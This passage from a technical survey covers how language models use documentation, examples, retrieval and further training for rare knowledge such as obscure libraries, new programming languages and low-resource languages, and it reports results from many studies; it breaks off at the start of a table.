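The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which have some presence in training text. In translation from English to Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with the examples from a grammar and 22.2 with the whole grammar. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports a similar experiment on Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, which also found parallel sentences more useful than the grammar.

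Grammatical information did help with a task that depends more on grammar, telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. Gemini did best overall when given the book's examples plus a long list of grammatical features, such as word order.

The Kalamang results closely match the code results. Both a Kalamang sentence and a line of Python have to contain exact forms that the model can't guess, and examples show these forms in use. Liu and colleagues' function descriptions and Aycock and colleagues' grammar explanations contain fewer of them.

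Explanations did much better in the test on 133 Ivy functions, where four of the five models scored highest when given pages without examples. This may be because a documentation page is a few hundred words about the one function the task needs, including its exact name and parameters, whereas very little of a grammar is relevant to any one sentence. An explanation also helped in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Manchu. The model wrote "go to the water" when given a short note on one particle, but correctly wrote "go by water" when given a longer passage explaining that the particle can also mark a means of travel.

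Models still struggle to apply rules without examples when there are many rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translating sentences using small artificial grammars written in formal notation, and found weaknesses when the grammar was larger or the script was unfamiliar.

### Libraries that change

When developers rename functions, move them or change their parameters, the training text still contains many examples of the old usage, which a model has to override. Functions it has never seen don't pose this problem. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark covering 300 libraries, GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower than on standard tests when it had to write code for a particular version of a library. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) sets similar problems in Python, and the strongest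 models tested solved about half.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested whether documentation helps models use library changes newer than their training data. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models with older training data to write a short program using each changed function. When the prompt contained only a brief description of the change, 75% of the programs made some use of the new version, and 43% of those ran without an error. When it also contained the full documentation, these figures rose to 93% and 66%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all programs that both used the new version and ran, about 32% without the full documentation and 62% with it.

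Functions with changed parameters or names were harder than entirely new ones. With documentation, 58% of the programs that adopted the change ran. For GPT-4o mini, the share was lower with documentation (70%) than without it (78%). Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates the strongest conflict because nearly everything the model remembers about it is still right. Telling the models to reason first and then check their code against the documentation raised the overall share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%.

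Ashik and colleagues counted a program as correct if it ran, without checking its output, so the true success rates are probably lower. They also tested old models. Newer models' training data includes these changes, but later changes cause the same problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a program that uses LangChain, a fast-changing library for building applications on language models. Three of the program's import statements, which load parts of a library, used locations that no longer worked.

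Majdoub and colleagues examined 100 programs that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written with LangChain and similar libraries, and found that 84 had at least one faulty import. The most common fault, with 93 cases, was importing a real component from the wrong location. In another 28 cases the component didn't exist, such as `OpenAIGym`, which a model tried to load from OpenAI's library. Documentation can easily correct a wrong location, but an invented component is a worse problem because no page describes it.

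Their method retrieves documentation for the libraries that a task needs, then checks the finished program and returns any errors to the model to fix. Across 300 tasks, it cut library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and by 42% to 55% for four other models. The share of programs that passed their checks rose by only 4% for GPT-5, which already did well without help, and by up to 16% for the others.

### Programs that define neural networks

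Programs that build neural networks make these difficulties worse, because the sizes of their parts have to match. Each layer of a network takes in a tensor, a block of numbers of a certain size, and outputs another. If one layer outputs 401,408 numbers and the next is built to take 25,088, the program stops. Even clear documentation for both layers doesn't give the size that this particular network needs.

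*DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such mismatches caused 77% of the crashes in an earlier analysis of 3,677 failures by eight models. The models also invented functions, such as `torch.nn.Concatenate`, which sounds like part of PyTorch but doesn't exist.

Searching the documentation with the task description worked badly. For one network that needed six TensorFlow functions, the top ten results included only one of them, because the description covered the network's structure while the documentation described single operations. Ma and colleagues therefore have the model list the functions it expects to need, and a program checks whether each one exists. If it does, BM25-style keyword search finds its page. If the model has invented the name, an embedding search looks for real functions with a similar meaning, so an invented name like `Concatenate` can still lead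 to the page for the function that joins tensors.

If a generated program crashes on a size mismatch, the system traces the tensors to find the layer responsible and gives the model that layer's size formula from the documentation. Across six open models and 100 tasks in three libraries, the system's share of programs that ran was on average 85% higher, in relative terms, than that of four simpler methods. Documentation accounts for only part of that gain, because the system also had the actual tensor sizes from running each program.

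## When retrieval fails: missing pages, missed pages and misused pages

Suppose the sports centre's programmers put 100 questions to a system that searches the Tidemark manuals, then trace what happened to each. For 10 questions, no page in the collection contains the answer. For another 20, the page exists, but the retriever doesn't return it. For 14, the model has the right page in its prompt and still answers wrongly. The other 56 answers are right.

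For the 10 questions that have no page, someone has to write the page or find it elsewhere, because a stronger model or a better search can't help. The 20 missed pages need a better retriever, and the 14 misused pages need a better reader or prompt. This table shows what each repair would achieve if it worked perfectly and the rest of the system stayed the same.

| Repair | Right answers out of 100 |
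|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| Add every missing page | 62 |
| Use a retriever that never misses | 72 |
| Use a reader that never misuses a page | 70 |

A perfect retriever would find the 20 missed pages but add only 16 right answers, because the reader would still misuse one page in five (14 out of 70). Adding ten new pages would yield only about 6 more right answers, since the retriever would miss some of them and the reader would misuse others. The retriever causes more errors than the reader, but a perfect reader would add 14 right answers, about as many as a perfect retriever.

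These invented figures assume that the model is always wrong without the page. Real models often answer from memory, which hides retrieval failures. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) told four models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, to answer only from the supplied text or decline. When the retriever had not returned all the necessary text, the models still got 35% to 71% of questions right on widely circulated material, such as Wikipedia. They got none right on PubLayNet, a set of scientific pages, but that result is probably based on few questions, because the retriever found a right page for about 90% of the text questions there. Checking only the answers would count the correct answers from memory as retrieval successes, so an audit has to check the retrieved pages too.

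The same experiments show why a fix has to address the specific way retrieval failed. Some questions needed two Wikipedia articles but named only one, and the three retrieved chunks contained all the evidence for just 22% of them. Jonah and colleagues had a language model extract a graph of facts from the articles. Following the graph's links to fetch up to two more chunks raised that share to 46% and raised accuracy by 12 to 22 points for all four models. Using the graph to add facts from pages the retriever had already found changed accuracy by between −4 and +6 points. The test had only 50 of these two-article questions.

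### Missing pages

Some knowledge was never written down. Badhe and colleagues include diagnostic workflows, legal procedures and technical practices in the long tail because few documents describe them. Tidemark's programmer may know that `coalesce_spans` mishandles bookings that run past midnight without having put it in the manual. The only ways to find out would be to interview the programmer or experiment with the function.

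It is hard to measure how much is missing in this way. As a rough indication, a web search in the *LLMpedia* experiment found no usable evidence for 28% of the sampled subjects that had no Wikipedia article. GPT-5-mini chose the subjects, though, so some may not be real.

Some pages exist but aren't in the collection. According to Badhe and colleagues, models that do well on bar exam questions often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. Courts publish many of these rules, so the fix is to add them to the index. Badhe and colleagues also cite a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patients, even though the prompts gave the relevant signs and symptoms. The models presumably lacked the medical knowledge that links those signs to the diseases, which more detail about the patients would not have supplied.

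A collection can also contain outdated pages. Suppose version 2 of Tidemark changes `gap` from seconds to minutes, but the index still contains the manual for version 1. The retriever finds that manual, the model reads it correctly, and the centre's program now bridges gaps of 900 minutes. This is worse than having no page, because the old page can make the model confident in a wrong answer. Developers can reduce the risk by storing a version number with each page and removing old pages, but few people are likely to keep doing this work for an obscure package.

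The hardest case is a page that was wrong from the start. Common facts appear in many places, so a careful reader can notice a disagreement, such as the two dates that reputable sources give for Mother Teresa's birth. The unit of Tidemark's `gap` setting appears on only one page. If that page contains a typing error, readers can't catch it by checking other pages, and copies on other websites will make the error look well supported. Digitising old documents introduces some errors. Badhe and colleagues mention a finding that language models insert archaic letters from the wrong period when correcting transcriptions of historical manuscripts.

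### Rare names in embedding retrievers

Even when the page exists, the retriever can miss it because the question is about an obscure name. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) documented this with plain questions made from Wikidata facts, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". The questions covered 24 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each. The paper compared BM25 with DPR, an embedding retriever trained on questions from Natural Questions and the Wikipedia passages that answer them. The table gives the share of questions for which one of the first 20 passages contained the answer.

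| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| All 24 relations | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "What is the capital of …?" | 77.3% | 90.6% |
| "Where was … born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is …'s child?" | 19.2% | 85.0% |

DPR did well on the subjects with the most links on Wikipedia and quickly got worse as subjects became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity because it only has to match the name "Arve Furset", while DPR has to give that name a vector unlike those of thousands of other people.

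DPR didn't need to see the rare names in training to find passages about them. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it further on birthplace questions about other people, with no names or places in common with the test. Its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, about the same as BM25's. Training only the passage encoder raised accuracy to 72.8%, whereas training only the question encoder raised it to 45.4%. Before this training, the vectors of the passages that answered birthplace questions were bunched together, so even a good question vector could not pick out the right one. However, the extra training lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and it did little for the other relations.

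Embedding models have improved a great deal since 2021, but mostly on well-known names. In the PopQA tests that Zhang and colleagues ran for RPDR, the much larger NV-Embed found an answer in its first ten passages for 89.9% of questions about frequent subjects, 36 points more than BM25. For the rarest group it reached only 55.0%, nearly 8 points less than BM25. On the questions of Sciavolino and colleagues, both reached about 48% for rare subjects.

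RPDR did much better than both on PopQA's rarest group because of its extra training on less popular subjects. Zhang and colleagues generated the training questions from Wikidata. To filter them, they trained a second model to turn an embedding back into text and kept only the questions it could reconstruct. They reasoned that a retriever can learn from a rare name only if the embedding preserves that name. Training on randomly chosen questions about the same kind of subject gave about two-thirds of RPDR's gain over Contriever on the rarest group, so the filter accounts for the rest.

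When asked where John XIX was born, Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch, which matched little more than "John", while RPDR found the eleventh-century pope. Zhang and colleagues read 50 questions that RPDR still missed and found that 72% involved names with unusual structure or rare characters, such as Ernő Noskó. BM25 handles these better, so they trained a small classifier to send each question to either BM25 or RPDR, which raised the hit rate for the rarest group by 4.6 points, to 79.1%. The gain would probably be smaller for questions that users phrase in their own way, because the training questions followed templates much like those in the tests, and the experiments with DPR suggest that this similarity matters a lot.

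Developers may also be able to predict which names a retriever will miss. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could estimate a subject's score on a retrieval test from its vector alone, with correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.78 for eight retrievers. For the test, they placed the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article among 799 unrelated ones. They searched with the vector of something linked to the subject in Wikidata, such as Romanesque architecture for a particular church, and counted a success if the right paragraph was in the first 50 results. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing. This test is much harder than searching with a question that names the subject, so 11% is not a normal hit rate.

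Their repair finds the risky names in a document, adds background on each from Wikipedia, and indexes the expanded text with the original. This raised retrieval scores by an average of 4.5 points out of 100 across three benchmarks. The method needs a reference work that covers the name, so it would not help with Tidemark.

### Pages that no question can bring back together

A request for a whole program may require several pages at once, and a retriever that compares vectors can't always return the right combination. Suppose, for example, that the collection has four pages, A, B, C and D, and each embedding has only two numbers. Most retrievers scale every vector to the same length, which puts the four pages on a circle. A question is another point on the circle, and the retriever returns the pages closest to it.

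If the pages lie around the circle in the order A, B, C, D, the two pages closest to a question are always neighbours. The retriever can return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A with C or B with D. Moving the points around the circle only changes which two pairs are impossible. With three numbers per vector, the pages can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and the retriever can return any of the six pairs.

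Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) give a general version in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose that a collection has n pages, that some question must be able to return each possible set of k pages, and that every page in the set must outscore every page outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each vector, must satisfy

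d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k pages. The proof rests on the fact that each set needs a question vector of its own. The vectors for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and only so many vectors that far apart fit in a space of d dimensions.

A collection of 10,000 pages contains about 50 million possible pairs (k = 2). With γ = 0.1, the bound is 17.7/2.4, or about 7.4, so the vectors must have at least 8 dimensions. The minimum rises to 233 dimensions for sets of 100 pages and 1,354 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines usually use fewer than 1,000.

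The true requirement is higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues also had a computer adjust the vectors directly, without any text, to find how many pages a given vector size can handle when every pair of pages must be retrievable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate about 500,000 pages for vectors of 512 numbers and 250 million for 4,096. A question that needs two pages of a small software manual is therefore far below the limit, which matters for very large collections and for questions that need many pages.

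Real retrievers fail long before that. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like. Each question is about who likes a particular thing, and two descriptions answer it. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their first 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. In a version with only 46 descriptions, vectors of 12 numbers are enough in principle, yet models using vectors of up to 4,096 numbers put fewer than 60% of the right descriptions in the first two places.

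Vector size can't explain the failure on 46 descriptions, so the cause must be how the models turn text into vectors. Training one of them on similar questions barely helped, raising the share found in the first ten results from near zero to 2.8%. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) argues that a retriever can be hard to train even when its vectors could represent the correct results. Vector size does seem to matter in at least one commercial setting. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), on product search with vectors of up to 384 numbers, attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to vectors that were too small.

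Keyword search can miss a page that uses different words from the question. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the embedding model Qwen3's by 39%. A language model that reads everything has neither problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with all 46 descriptions in its prompt, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. This is practical for 46 short texts, but a large collection would first need a retriever to narrow it down.

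### Pages that share no words with the question

The useful page often differs from the question in subject as well as wording. For example, a request for code to merge bookings may need a page about how a programming language handles loops. Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) built *BRIGHT* to test retrieval in such cases, with 1,384 questions in 12 sets. For seven of the sets, they took questions from Stack Exchange and counted a web page as relevant if a good answer linked to it and three reviewers agreed that it helped. They also added unhelpful pages that Google returned for the same topic, so that a retriever that only matches topics would do badly.

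One of the other sets uses Pony, a rare programming language. Each of its 112 questions describes a programming problem, and the relevant pages are the parts of the Pony manual that explain the syntax the solution needs. On average, 22.5 of the 7,894 passages are relevant to a question.

The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Each relevant passage in place r contributes 1/log₂(r + 1), and the score is the total as a percentage of the best possible total. If the only relevant passage is in third place, the score is 50.

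SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which scored 59.0 on a collection of ordinary search tests, scored 18.3 on BRIGHT. None of the 13 retrievers tested on BRIGHT averaged above 25. On its Pony questions, BM25 scored 7.9, most embedding models scored lower, and the best embedding model scored 22.0.

Searching with a language model's reasoning about the question, as well as the question itself, raised the average retrieval score by up to 12.2 points. BM25 gained the most, probably because the reasoning supplied technical words that the question lacked. But better retrieval improved the answers only modestly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also graded the answers, scored 77.7 on the Stack Exchange questions without any pages, 79.6 with the best retriever's pages and 81.8 with the reference pages. Most of these questions concern subjects that the model already knew well, so the differences might be larger for rare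 subjects.

Systems that reason while they search now do much better. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that the top two systems on BRIGHT's public ranking scored 63.4 and 50.9 as of 13 March 2026. A search agent built on GPT-5.4-mini reached 53.4 in *A New Role for Relevance* (2026). Single retrievers given only the original question have improved much less. In the scores that *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) collects, three retrievers specially trained for such searches average 24 to 29, but only 5 to 13 on Pony, a rare language whose manual is still among the hardest things for them to search.

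BRIGHT's reference pages are imperfect, which limits how high these scores can go. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine the pages for the Stack Exchange questions, and a fair number had little to do with the question. The experts also listed the separate points that a full answer to each question must cover, about four on average, and found pages for each point. Under the old score, a retriever could do well by returning five passages on the same point. In the new test, BM25 did poorly with a single search but became competitive when GPT-5-mini or Qwen3.5 could search again in different words.

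### Enough information, and a wrong answer

A page on the right subject may lack the information needed to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a retrieved text *sufficient* if it contains enough to support a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

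The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so nobody needs to know the right answer to apply it. But a page that gives the wrong unit for `gap` would also count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the text contains the known answer, the method behind most of the hit rates above, matched them on 81%.

Joren and colleagues sorted four models' answers to questions from three collections by whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer the question. Even in a collection that supplies 20 passages with each question, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of questions. With sufficient text, the larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were usually right, but when they were not, they mostly gave a wrong answer instead of declining. With insufficient text, they gave many more wrong answers, although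 35% to 62% of their answers were still right. Some of the right answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses at questions with only two possible answers.

The models also declined fewer questions when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Declining less often is good when the text contains the answer, but these models also declined less often when the text was on the right subject but lacked the answer.

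One remedy is to let a separate program decide when to withhold the model's answer. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its chance of being right, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Among the questions answered, the share of right answers was up to 10 points higher than with the estimate alone. On one difficult collection, adding the label did not help the smallest model, Gemma. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer often gave more right answers, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

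Newer models show a weaker form of the problem. In tests by Xie and colleagues, a search tool made most models only slightly more likely to answer unanswerable questions, but they still answered about half of them.

### Distraction and conflict

Retrieving more passages makes the prompt more likely to include the right one, but also adds more irrelevant text. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions that the text was sufficient to answer, and that raising it further to 10,000 had almost no effect. Beyond some point, a longer prompt costs more to process and distracts the model without adding evidence. Similarly, for translations into Kalamang, a few hundred well-chosen words from the grammar book worked better than the whole book.

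Passages can also look relevant without being useful. *LURE-RAG* (Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis, 2026) reorders the retrieved passages by how much each one helps. During training, the researchers put one passage at a time in the prompt and record how good the model's answer is. A small ranking program learns to predict this from features such as word overlap and the rarity of the question's words. It came within 2% to 3% of the strongest neural method in the comparison, and a neural version did up to 3% better than the best existing method. The method needs training questions with known answers, which a rare subject seldom has. It also ignores how passages affect one another, although two passages that help separately might contradict each other.

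How much distraction matters depends on the model. In the undated paper *When does Retrieval Work on Reasoning-Intense Tasks?*, Shi, Yen and colleagues gave models up to five solved problems as reference material. Llama 3.1 (70B) and a small DeepSeek model got considerably worse as the number of problems grew, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed. In Do and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 also kept most of its right answers when the retriever missed a source. Zhao and colleagues still found some difficulties in their 2026 case studies, where weaker retrievers led the agents to speculate and reuse passages of little value.

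When a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training, the model may rely on the wrong one. Davinci-003 often gave up a correct answer from memory after reading a poor paragraph. Models writing code for libraries that had changed reverted to the old version of a familiar function even with the new documentation in the prompt. Neither source is always right, but for rare facts the page is usually more reliable because the model remembers them so poorly.

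The models that Jonah and colleagues tested in 2026 were told to rely on the page but still drew on memory for many answers. That did no harm when the memory was right. But with Tidemark, a model that can't find the line about seconds might fall back on what other libraries do and suggest `gap=15`.

Conflicts also make errors hard to count. Some of the answers that Joren and colleagues examined were marked wrong only because the page disagreed with the benchmark's official answer. A model that repeats the page faithfully in such a case is doing what its developers wanted.

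### Choosing an algorithm and carrying it out

Shi and colleagues measured how well models use reference material when the retriever is nearly perfect. They took problems from three programming contest sites (LeetCode, AtCoder and USACO, the American computing olympiad) and two collections of mathematics problems. For each problem, they found other problems or theorems that used the same method by matching topic tags and then checking the matches by hand. Four models from 2024 tried each problem with no reference material, with random material and with the matched material.

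The effect ranged from a 66% relative drop in performance to a 50% gain. Every model did better on the USACO problems with matched material than with random material. The gains were small and inconsistent on LeetCode and one of the mathematics collections, and the material often made results worse on AtCoder and the other mathematics collection.

To find out why, the researchers read the models' original mistakes on 30 problems that the models solved with retrieval and 45 that they did not. (A later passage in the paper gives the total as 54.) They sorted the mistakes into misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong algorithm and carrying out the right algorithm incorrectly. The problems solved with retrieval were mostly ones where the model had first chosen the wrong algorithm, often one that gave correct answers but ran too slowly. On one USACO problem, a model that had searched a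 list item by item switched to binary search, which halves the part left to search at each step, after reading a solution that used it.

Retrieval rarely corrected mistakes in carrying out an algorithm. On one LeetCode problem, the model planned a suitable solution but did not keep track of an earlier result that the next step needed. The retrieved solution had a similar structure and handled this correctly, but the model repeated its mistake. Shi and colleagues note that models often stuck to their first approach even when the prompt contained clearly helpful material.

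Documentation helped models write the exact line they needed in the tests on Polars and Ivy because they lacked an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a setting, and could copy it from the page. In a contest problem, the model has to fit the method to new details, and no page contains the result. A program that uses Tidemark would require both, so the manual would help with the function names but much less with the logic that connects them.

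The strongest evidence that newer models still have this weakness comes from Brainfuck, where GPT-5.4 typically chose the right algorithm but made small errors in the code. Brainfuck is an extreme case, though. In an ordinary language, a model as strong as GPT-5.4 would probably make far fewer of these errors than the models Shi and colleagues tested.

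## Retrieval compared with further training

Retrieval has to supply the material again for every question, while further training stores it in the model's parameters. Further training can be continued pre-training or *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning usually means training on examples of a task, such as questions paired with answers, although some researchers use the word for both kinds of training.

Whether retrieval or training works better seems to depend on how often the model needs the material. A model writing a program in an unfamiliar language, for example, needs that language's grammar in every line.

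### Four remedies for Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues, whose models solved about 1% of hard problems in Gleam and MoonBit, tried two changes to the prompt and two kinds of training. The first change added the five solved examples most similar to the problem. For the second, GPT-4o mini planned the program, wrote a search query for each step and summarised the documentation it found.

The researchers collected code from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories and removed files that overlapped with the test problems. Continued pre-training used all the remaining code plus the official documentation, a total of 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit. Fine-tuning used only functions with a written description, 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. The table gives the share of attempts by Qwen 2.5 Coder (32 billion parameters) that passed every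 test on the hardest benchmark.

| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five solved examples | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Continued pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |

Across all models and benchmarks, solved examples beat documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons. They also cut syntax errors by 15%, while documentation cut them by 9%. Examples similarly did better than explanations in the Kalamang tests.

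To check whether the search had missed the right pages, the researchers identified the parts of the documentation the test problems needed and had GPT-4.1 condense them into one manual, which they corrected and put in every prompt. Because they built the manual around the test problems, the score with it is roughly the highest that retrieval could achieve with this model. On the easy HumanEval problems in MoonBit, the model scored 32.5% with the manual, close to the 34.7% from fine-tuning. On the hardest benchmark, it scored only 6.6% in MoonBit and 1.8% in Gleam. Better search would therefore not have closed the gap, though a stronger model might get more from the same manual.

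Continued pre-training used about 8 times as much text as fine-tuning for Gleam and 27 times as much for MoonBit, so its higher scores are weaker evidence that it is the better method than they seem. Being able to use more text is still a practical advantage for a new language, where few functions come with descriptions. Giagnorio and colleagues also continued pre-training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The average score on the hardest benchmark, over both models and both languages, was about 15%.

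### Adding back the ability to follow instructions

Continued pre-training works best on a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions as an assistant must. Applying it to an instruction-tuned model can damage the model's ability to follow instructions, and repeating the instruction tuning afterwards would take a lot of computing, as well as data that developers rarely publish.

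Giagnorio and colleagues borrowed a shortcut from earlier research on language models. It needs a base model and its developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model, and has three steps:

1. Continue the base model's pre-training on the new language.
2. Subtract each parameter of the original base model from the matching parameter of the instruction-tuned version.
3. Add these differences to the parameters of the model from step 1.

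If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruction-tuned version and 0.48 in the base model after training on Gleam, the difference between the first two is 0.03, and adding it to 0.48 gives a final value of 0.51. An ordinary processor can do this subtraction and addition. The method assumes that the changes from learning Gleam and from learning to follow instructions mostly don't interfere with each other. This isn't guaranteed, so the method has to be tested.

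| Hardest benchmark | Pre-training only | With the difference added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B: Gleam | 12.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B: MoonBit | 25.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3, 8B: Gleam | 4.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3, 8B: MoonBit | 19.9% | 19.8% |

The average rose from about 15% to just over 25%. Part of Qwen 3's gain may come from thinking, because its instruction-tuned version is a reasoning model and the difference also carries over that training. The smaller model's syntax errors in MoonBit rose from 545 to 1,863, while the larger model's fell from 645 to 171. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had too little capacity for both the grammar and the instructions.

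The best of these scores is still far below the 71% that Qwen 2.5 Coder reaches in Python on the same problems. But the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned Qwen 3 four times its size by an average of 12 points, so the right training can matter more than model size for a new language.

### The first comparisons on facts

Early results on facts favored retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States after the models' training data ended. Guessing would score 25%. They continued the models' pre-training on Wikipedia articles about the events, either as written or with ten paraphrases of each passage, and compared this with retrieval from the same articles.

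| Model | Unaided | Trained on articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48% | 50% | 59% | 88% | 83% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 22% | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| Orca 2 | 46% | 51% | 57% | 88% | 83% |

Accuracy rose with each paraphrase the researchers added, as one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on varied wording. But retrieval alone beat every kind of training, and it worked less well on models that had been trained first. The test favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 had written each question from one of the passages in the collection. On existing exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, retrieval still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by less than ten percentage points.

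Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, studied obscure subjects. They fine-tuned twelve models on questions and answers that another model had generated from Wikipedia summaries. On PopQA, fine-tuning raised Mistral's closed-book accuracy from 21% to 31%, with the largest gains on the least popular subjects. Giving Mistral the right summary without fine-tuning raised accuracy to 80%. With a real retriever, accuracy was 60%, still about twice the accuracy from fine-tuning.

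Combining retrieval with further training helped most models with up to 3 billion parameters and gave mixed results for larger ones. Training can also damage a model's ability to answer from text it is given. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 76% of PopQA questions when given the right summary. After fine-tuning of all its parameters, it answered only 33% with the summary, although its score without the summary had improved. This damage disappeared when Soudani and colleagues used a memory-saving version of LoRA, a method that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. StableLM2 then answered 82% correctly with the summary.

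They also improved results without any training by having a program pick the sentence most relevant to the question from the retrieved documents and repeat it at the top of the prompt. This beat every combination of fine-tuning and ordinary retrieval in their tests.

### New facts and invented answers

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model worse on facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could answer them, counting a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

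The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. At the point where its test accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. With more passes it learned the rest, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

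where K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown examples the model has learned. If half of the set is unknown, the formula gives about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

In the most extreme case, the training set contained only facts the model did not know. After 50 passes, the model's accuracy was 56% on the questions it had originally answered most reliably, compared with 96% when training stopped early. It gained almost nothing on test questions it had originally been unable to answer, where its accuracy was 3%.

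*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study which found that after a model learns a new fact, it gives the words of that fact's answer a much higher probability, even in unrelated contexts. This may be one way that training on new facts causes hallucinations.

Stopping early or removing unknown facts from the training set avoided most of the harm, but neither helps a developer who wants to add those facts. The experiment also added facts only as question-and-answer pairs, with no other text mixed in. Later methods used other formats and mixed in other text.

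### Restating a small corpus

If a model needs to see a fact in many wordings to learn it, another language model can write them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then took many pairs and triples from the list and wrote a passage on how the items in each were related in the text. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original.

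Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 39.5% of multiple-choice questions about the texts before training and 56.2% after continued pre-training on the new passages. Training on the original texts alone made the model worse, and simple paraphrases helped less and less as their number grew. With retrieval, the model scored 60.4% without the continued pre-training and 62.6% with it.

The retriever found the right article for 99.6% of questions, so most of the remaining errors came from the reader. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt. Using a stronger reader therefore raised the score far more than training the weaker one did.

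Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to rework each document. The model first lists ways to study that text, such as a timeline, quiz questions or an analogy, then writes them out as training material. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on questions about companies' financial filings.

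| Training or prompt | Wikipedia | Finance |
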